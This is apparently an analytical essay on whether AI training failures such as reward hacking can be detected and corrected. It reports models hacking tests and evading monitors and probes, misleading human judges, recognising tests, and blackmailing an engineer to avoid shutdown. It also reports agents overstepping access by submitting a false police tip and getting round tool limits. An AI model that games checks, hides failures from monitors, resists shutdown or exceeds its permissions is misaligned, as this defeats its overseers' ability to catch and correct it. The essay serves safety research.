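EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows the same gap between ability and inclination. The research group, which works with openly available models, trained four models on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. The group also trained smaller Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning on problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Hacking developed very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts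 told the models to look for exploits. Precursors found in one model may therefore be poor predictors of hacking in another.

### Other early signs

In a separate experiment, EleutherAI tried to measure the probability of an exploit while it was still rare. The researchers trained a copy of a model to use exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from there. They corrected for how much less likely the original was than the copy to start that way. For example, if the copy writes an opening one time in 100 and the original one time in 100,000, each exploit that follows counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

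At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The estimates became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to find by ordinary testing. The trend in the estimates was more useful, because over the first few checkpoints it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of answers from ten in which it didn't. This was an easy test, since eight of the ten negative cases came from models not trained on exploits. The experiment also used supervised training on examples, so it did not show that the trend can predict what reinforcement learning will discover.

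Some internal signals rise along with hacking rather than before it. Wu and Tang studied models that tried to tamper with tests, gave up and later succeeded. They built a "shortcut" score from pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to coding. The score distinguished hacks from other answers very well, and developers could build it without having seen the exploit. But its average rose at about the same time as the hacking rate. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations can reveal hacking before the text of an answer does. A monitor could use this to stop the answer, but not to predict what the model will do later in training.

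Another possible precursor is how often the model hacks before training begins. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was secretly given points for using a particular word. The table shows how often the word appeared at the start and how long it took to appear in half of the stories.

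| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied between answers. This variation gave almost no warning, because it peaked within two steps of the point where half the answers contained the word. This timing is expected, since a yes-or-no outcome varies most when half the answers are yes.

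How often a model hacks at the start of training is a less reliable predictor of when failure begins if other parts of the training change. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more at the start could reach onset later than one that hacked less, and repeated runs with the same settings also differed.

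The researchers therefore built a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It samples simulated answers and updates the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs, including how a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because five runs are a small sample of a very variable process. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with the standard orders they tried.

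This is a strong result for the gradualist, because a weaker model's failures helped predict and postpone a stronger model's. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of problems in which the model has already used the loophole, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but not which new exploit a model will find.

### From a small test to a large release

Developers may test a model on a thousand questions and then release it to answer millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst of those millions will be. The method measures each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The model might answer each of the thousand questions once without failing, but the probabilities still differ between questions, and the highest ones give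 information about rarer, riskier questions.

Let p(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that

−ln p(n) = k·n^(−c),

where k and c are constants. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

−ln(−ln p(n)) = c·ln n − ln k.

The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it. They justify this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three standard distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel, produces this straight line.

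Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase in the number of questions will again reduce it by a third.

| Number of questions | Probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
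| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Measuring a probability of one in a million would normally take millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful answer and calculating its probability from the model's probabilities for each successive word. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of wording the same harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled many answers to each question instead, and their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

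The main tests used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

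They also gave a model many different background instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

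The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people who want harmful answers may change their approach after a refusal. The forecast also relies on only ten questions, which makes it sensitive to luck. The experiments covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, but the multiple can be much larger for real services.

A forecast based on the ten highest scores can also miss a failure with a separate cause, even if it is excellent for ordinary questions. Suppose one question in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A test with 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of including none of these, and the scores on other questions give no evidence of the phrase's effect.

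This method mainly helps the gradualist with releasing a finished model. It extrapolates to more questions but not to stronger optimization, so developers would need to repeat it for each new version.

### Failures without a visible precursor

EleutherAI found exploits that came before any sign of intent. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained none of these words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, but in only 16.7% of 192 at a later one. A model can plan an exploit without using any of these words, but the early cases looked accidental to the researchers. This matches Beigi and colleagues' example of the model that first defended its hack as correct. A monitor that looks for exploit reasoning could therefore miss the earliest hacks and detect the problem only once the hacking is deliberate.

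Useful abilities can also appear without a gradual rise in the obvious measure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next word stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump differed from run to run, and some small models never learned the task.

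Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to changes in attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. When they copied the new patterns into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint recovered most of the later performance. Much of what the model needed was therefore in place before the jump, but the researchers could discover this only by using the later checkpoint. Most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a gradual rise lasting a few hundred steps could have escaped notice.

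An average over many runs might still change smoothly, as Zhao and colleagues found when they varied model size. This average helps developers estimate the risk of a jump, but not predict when it will happen in the run they are watching.

To use precursors of reward hacking as a warning, developers also need to know what to ask about. Beigi and colleagues' direct questions don't name an exploit, but each one comes with a program, and the combined score uses only programs that contain a known hack. Developers can't build a set of such programs for a weakness nobody has discovered. A model that behaves differently when tested might also give misleading answers.

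The activation patterns are more promising, because they still worked fairly well on kinds of exploit that the researchers hadn't used to build them. If one program showed an ability clearly and another didn't, the patterns ranked the pair correctly 81% to 86% of the time. But all the exploits were ways of fooling the same kind of coding test, and the researchers built the patterns from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common. A harder test would use patterns from one training run to monitor another run on a different kind of task, with a weakness that the people monitoring it didn't know about.

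## When nobody measures the target

A failure can start small and grow slowly, as the gradualist hopes, and still go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues could watch the target fall because their gold reward model computed it for every answer. Even precursors are useful only to developers who have measured the target at some point. A growing gap between the proxy and the target looks like success to developers who measure only the proxy.

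In the call centre, a manager who sees closed calls rise from 12 to 20 an hour will raise the bonus again, even if solved problems have fallen from 8 to 6.

The manager could miss the decline for four reasons. The target may be costly to measure, since somebody would have to ring callers back and ask what happened. The effects of bad advice may be delayed, as when advice about a boiler causes no trouble until winter. The people who check may make the same errors as the proxy, like a supervisor who listens to recordings and prefers quick, confident calls. Or staff may behave differently when tested, because they recognize the number the supervisor uses for test calls. More money solves the first problem, but the other three can remain however many test calls the manager pays for.

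### Fixing the problems that people can see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth treats these cases as breakdowns of trial and error, the usual engineering process of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this process works, so safety research should focus on the ways it could fail. Wentworth's own examples don't depend on either of the two causes of failure that were already well known: a sudden jump in capability, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive.

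In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as many problems as before. Customers probably have more problems later, because nobody sees what needs fixing.

Wentworth makes the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. RLHF corrects the faults people notice but also rewards answers whose faults people regularly overlook. Selection alone has this effect, even if the system is neither clever nor trying to deceive anyone.

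Companies reward employees for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. Wentworth attributes that to 20th-century technology being too weak to wipe everyone out. He says large organizations do hide problems at every level, and the important ones often come out only after a disaster.

Commenters on the essay objected that trial and error can partly work. They argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that research can improve the balance, for instance by finding particular failures early enough to develop better methods. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare, and that companies already fix whatever their customers and engineers can easily notice, so extra research on RLHF would seldom change the outcome.

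It can be hard to tell from inside a company who is right. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious failures and 5% of subtle ones.

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All failures | Failures that reviewers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 12% | 9.1% |
| After training that fixes obvious failures | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 0.19% |
| After training that disguises half of them | 0.1% | 7% | 7.1% | 0.44% |

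Reported failures fall by 98% in the second row and 95% in the third, while actual failures fall by more than 80% in the second but only about 40% in the third. Training helped both times, as the commenters would expect. But nearly all the remaining failures are of the kind reviewers miss, as Wentworth would expect, so the company would need a new way of examining the answers to find out which row describes its situation.

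### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Reviewers can also miss a failure because they are looking for something else. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting one that works. Nobody asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, so the plans spread until somebody realizes that it can. Testing the generator as a source of power would not have revealed this risk.

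Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes two milder failures in real products, both of which look obvious in hindsight. The early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Nobody seems to have tested Google's Gemini image generator on historical figures.

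Developers could ask an AI what they should test for, but they would then have to judge its advice. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the stranger is performing a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and finding out by experiment could kill him.

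Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of an engine could have revealed that it would make people less intelligent and more aggressive. It took decades of use on a very large scale to reveal those effects.

Wentworth's last argument comes from a passage by Christiano on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several kinds of persuasion and see which works. But no quick result shows how well someone has helped Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents, and it can reduce reports by discouraging complaints.

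Christiano expects people to manage for a while by recognizing such problems and improving the proxies. As the whole system gets more complicated, this job becomes too hard for human reasoning and starts to depend on its own trial and error, which also pursues an easily measured goal. There "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. The failure is gradual throughout, so it meets the first two conditions of the gradualist reply, but it fails the third. One commenter pointed out, however, that Christiano considers the effect much less important than Wentworth does.

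Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more optimistic about AI, concede part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. For the programs that choose what people see on social media, attributing harm is "extremely hard", and research on the harms remains inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others social media.

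Suppose an app raises the share of its users with a sleep disorder from 10% to 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58,000 users and 58,000 comparable people who don't use the app. If the app had 500 million users, it would harm 2.5 million of them. No reviewer could find this failure by reading what the app showed any one person, and once almost everyone uses the app, researchers have few people left to compare users with.

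### How many checks an audit needs

When reviewers can recognize a failure in a single case, we can calculate how many cases they have to check. If a system fails in a share p of cases and reviewers check m cases chosen at random, the chance that they see no failures is about e^(−pm), as with rare exploits in best-of-n. That chance falls to 5% when pm = ln 20, or about 3. So if m checks turn up no failures, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m.

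Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

Reviewers who recognize only a share s of failures report them at a rate of sp, so they need about 3/(sp) checks. The table is based on ten minutes per check and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Share of failures that reviewers recognize | Checks without a failure needed to exclude 1 in 10,000 | Years of work for one person |
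|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 25 |
| 1% | 3,000,000 | 250 |
| 0% | no number is enough | – |

This supports the commenters' view that observability comes in degrees and is worth improving. A method that raises the share of failures reviewers recognize from 1% to 10% cuts the work by nine tenths. But reviewers can't learn the share from the checks themselves. If they find nothing in 300,000 checks, they can't tell whether they would have recognized one failure in ten or none at all.

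Developers can estimate the share of failures that reviewers catch by planting known failures among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. The estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones, and training may have favoured a kind that reviewers find harder to spot.

False alarms add to the work. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of good answers, then 30,000 checks of a system that fails once in 10,000 cases will produce about 300 false alarms and 3 real failures. Somebody has to recheck all of them carefully enough to tell which failures are real.

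### Judges who could not see the facts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes failures harder to recognize. The researchers trained one language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

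The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. To determine which were right, the researchers relied on people working without a time limit for the answers and a full set of tests for the programs. The false-acceptance figures below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

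| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. On the questions, the trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less.

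In the first row, the share of wrong answers that judges recognized fell from 59% to 35%. If its model's real error rate stayed the same, a company relying on these judges would see reported errors fall by about 41%. An audit would need about 86,000 checks to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 after training, compared with 51,000 before.

Later work has weakened the study considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) attributed much of the result to serious bugs. The training program cut each passage to about a tenth of the average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

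Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the questions with the general reward model. When they used a newer language model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the divergence disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the divergence did not come back. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but doesn't fully explain the original result. They found that the original program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human judgments.

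Their findings make the study poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the people in the original study did accept more wrong answers. A judge who has never seen the passage is an extreme case of someone who can't measure the target. Training against that judge produced answers that also fooled people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it.

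Chandna and colleagues discovered the problem when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the model they started from already chose B in 88.5% of cases. They hadn't counted the letters, though doing so would have taken almost no effort.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a certain trigger. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. A detector can therefore do very well on planted failures and still miss the ones that arise in training. But if a model has processed only part of a problem, its activations may contain little information about whether its program is wrong.

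### The update that users liked

ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, provides better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

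Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

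The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1%. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, they will together still miss 10%, and developers who treat them as independent will underestimate the share of missed failures tenfold.

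OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode partly supports the gradualist, because wide use revealed within days what testing had missed. The problem was easier to catch because flattery is easy to see in a single conversation and people at OpenAI could compare the new version with the previous week's. If sycophancy had increased slightly with each of several updates, users' ratings might have risen every time, and no version would have stood out.

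Some of the possible harm would also take longer to show. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI mentions emotional over-reliance as one concern. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so if over-reliance took a year to develop, researchers would struggle to tell which update had caused it. According to the same statement, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a small average effect could matter a great deal.

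OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release if testers have concerns, even when the metrics look good. The sycophancy tests address a failure the company now knows about. Acting on testers' impressions could also help with unknown failures, if the company is willing to delay a product that its users like because a few testers feel uneasy.

### Failures already in the records

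People can also overlook a failure recorded in their own files. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident from 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

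The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Officers then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask who had sent it. Defences that stop small failures without reporting them can deprive developers of the warnings the gradualist reply relies on.

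Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. That is reassuring about those cases, but how much it implies about cases Anthropic has not found depends on how good the search was.

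An earlier search by Anthropic shows how an audit can miss incidents. In July 2026, the company looked for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The AI agents that gathered the transcripts had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

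Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them. The rule of 3/m applies only to the collection from which reviewers draw their cases.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a good sign but a weak test of the scan, because a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. If there were four more incidents, such a scan would miss all of them about 8% of the time. The scan's designers also knew what the first four looked like.

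### Models that recognize a test

An audit can fail even with perfect reviewers if the system behaves well whenever it is being tested. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. The failure rate developers see will then be a tenth of the real one. If reviewers also recognize only a tenth of the failures they see, ruling out a real failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 3 million checks. Reading records of real use avoids the problem of detectable tests, unless the model behaves differently whenever it detects signs that somebody might read them.

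Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, though an important one. They argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and because progress in AI improves detection as well as deception. Activations did reveal some kinds of reward hacking in the experiments on precursors, but Wen and colleagues' detector shows that detecting one kind of failure doesn't guarantee detecting another.

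Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a version of the gradualist inference. It argues that the company's current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about, partly because of experience with earlier models. That experience is reassuring only to the extent that the company could notice misalignment in those models. The report lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

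Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

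The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with each stronger model, so the case for low risk will depend increasingly on the monitoring they doubted.

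## What a correction removes

Developers who have seen a failure still have to remove its cause, and the obvious fix may remove only the example they saw. When the call-centre manager stopped paying for calls shorter than a minute, staff kept callers on hold for sixty-one seconds.

### The AI that was told to make people happy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a longer story of this kind, about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. The AI comes to understand the world better and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.

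A slightly smarter version of the AI plans to use cocaine, so the programmers penalize every drug on the current list of prohibited substances. The next version considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list. The programmers then penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

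Much of what the gradualist assumes is true in the story. Capability rises in small steps, the early failures are only plans, and the programmers see each one and respond at once. The only problem until the last round is that their repairs are inadequate. In the last round, the failure also becomes irreversible.

Write Πᵢ for the options open to the AI in round i, and Uᵢ for the objective it maximizes. Each round has four steps:

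1. The best option in Πᵢ under Uᵢ is Xᵢ, which the programmers reject.
2. They write a penalty Pᵢ meant to cover Xᵢ and everything like it. The new objective is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.
3. The best option in Πᵢ is now Xᵢ*, which looks acceptable.
4. The options grow to Πᵢ₊₁. The best one under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which is very like Xᵢ but just outside the penalty.

The programmers test their repair against the options the AI already has, but the next failure comes from options it gains later. Suppose the AI has 40 harmful options that score higher on the proxy than honest help does. If each penalty covers half of them and each gain in capability adds 20 more, the programmers face 40 harmful options in every round. If each penalty covers 90%, the number settles at about 22. It reaches zero only if the penalties also cover options that nobody has thought of.

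Arbital gives three preconditions for the pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that when one option is blocked, it can find a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works in almost the same way, but nobody can check every substitute for heroin. And the developers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess programs don't need an endless list of forbidden moves, because checkmate defines winning exactly.

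LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, calls problems of this type "patch-resistant" because simple solutions only make the difficulty reappear somewhere else. The term is relative to what people currently know how to build, so a patch-resistant problem may still have a solution. Arbital suggests having the AI choose from approved kinds of plan, rather than from any plan that nobody has forbidden.

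### Would sensible developers keep patching?

Christiano replied in the article's comments that the reasoning was basically sensible, but he read it as an argument against one way of building AI, in which the system pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximize something minus an improvised penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to abandon a design that needed endless penalties and to work mostly on designs that could succeed or that had subtle flaws. He added that "do this but not that" is only one example of an improvised proxy, and that such proxies look unpromising in general.

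Yudkowsky suggested that the underlying disagreement was about whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich set of options. Christiano favoured "approval agents", which do what an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the details.

Current training fits both descriptions, at different stages. Language models first learn from text, examples of good answers and human judgments rather than from a written goal like happiness, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards a high score over an enormous range of programs and actions, and developers subtract points for hacks they have seen, so this stage largely meets Arbital's preconditions. In the coding experiment described earlier, hacking moved to the remaining exploit when researchers closed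 the other two.

Developers also patch models through their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems, first without any rule against cheating and then with increasingly strict ones. The strictest listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the system that ran the test. Four models cheated more under a rule than without one. The shift fits Arbital's argument, but the strictest rule removed about three quarters of the cheating, a much better result than the programmers in the story achieved.

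### Penalties, and the detectors they depend on

A penalty can reduce hacking on tasks it never covered. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers subtracted points whenever a 7-billion-parameter model hacked its training task. Larger penalties also reduced its hacking on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. The model kept its ability to do the task honestly. But the researchers could tell which answers were hacks, whereas developers usually have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes.

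In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, where it could hack by replacing the tests. They tried two monitors and penalized the answers each one flagged. One was a larger language model that read the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's activations. Both had been accurate before training began, yet most of the ten training runs with each monitor still ended in hacking.

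Reward alone can't teach a model the difference between not hacking and not being caught. Suppose 100 of a model's first 1,000 answers are hacks, and the monitor catches 90 of them but misses 10 that come with a plausible explanation. Training makes hacks like the 90 rarer and hacks like the 10 more common. If the model later produces 500 hacks per 1,000 answers, all with plausible explanations that the monitor misses, developers will see the number of reported hacks fall from 90 to zero, even though the model is hacking five times as often.

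Wong and colleagues found a similar shift. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the language-model judge. The judge was slightly more likely to miss these hacks.

They then built an artificial monitor by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Even at 70% accuracy, it matched or outperformed both real monitors. At 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, less than the 1.25 or so for an honest attempt. If the 10% of hacks it missed instead had something in common, the model could learn to produce only those and earn at least 3 points each time. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a penalty will work.

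The probe failed in two stages. The model first found hacks that the probe already misclassified. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe scored the same text as more innocent. Wong and colleagues worry more about the second stage, since the shift might also break other tools that read activations, without any sign in the answers.

A better probe prevented hacking, but training could still make it less reliable as a detector. The researchers trained the probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with it, no hacking occurred and the activations didn't shift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted away from it about as far as they had from the original probe. Developers who use one detector to penalize a model therefore need a different one to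 check the result.

Strong or frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but the model also learned to evade the monitor more often. Adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that could earn points by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, and to a biography writer that could earn points by inventing facts. Some of the resulting designs reduced hacking to its level before training.

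### Repairs closer to the cause

Developers can also repair the proxy, which removes the incentive to hack it. The model may still be able to hack, however, and may start again if it meets another flawed test. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes what the model has learned since. But developers should expect the same failure if they retrain it on the same data with the same proxy. If the cause is older than the checkpoint, it will still be there after the rollback.

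The blackmail that Anthropic studied is an example of a failure with an older cause. In 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 did this mainly because of a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would not have filled that gap.

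The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests after training on each of several new sets of examples. The test scenarios were of three kinds, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
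| The same, with about three times as much text | 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

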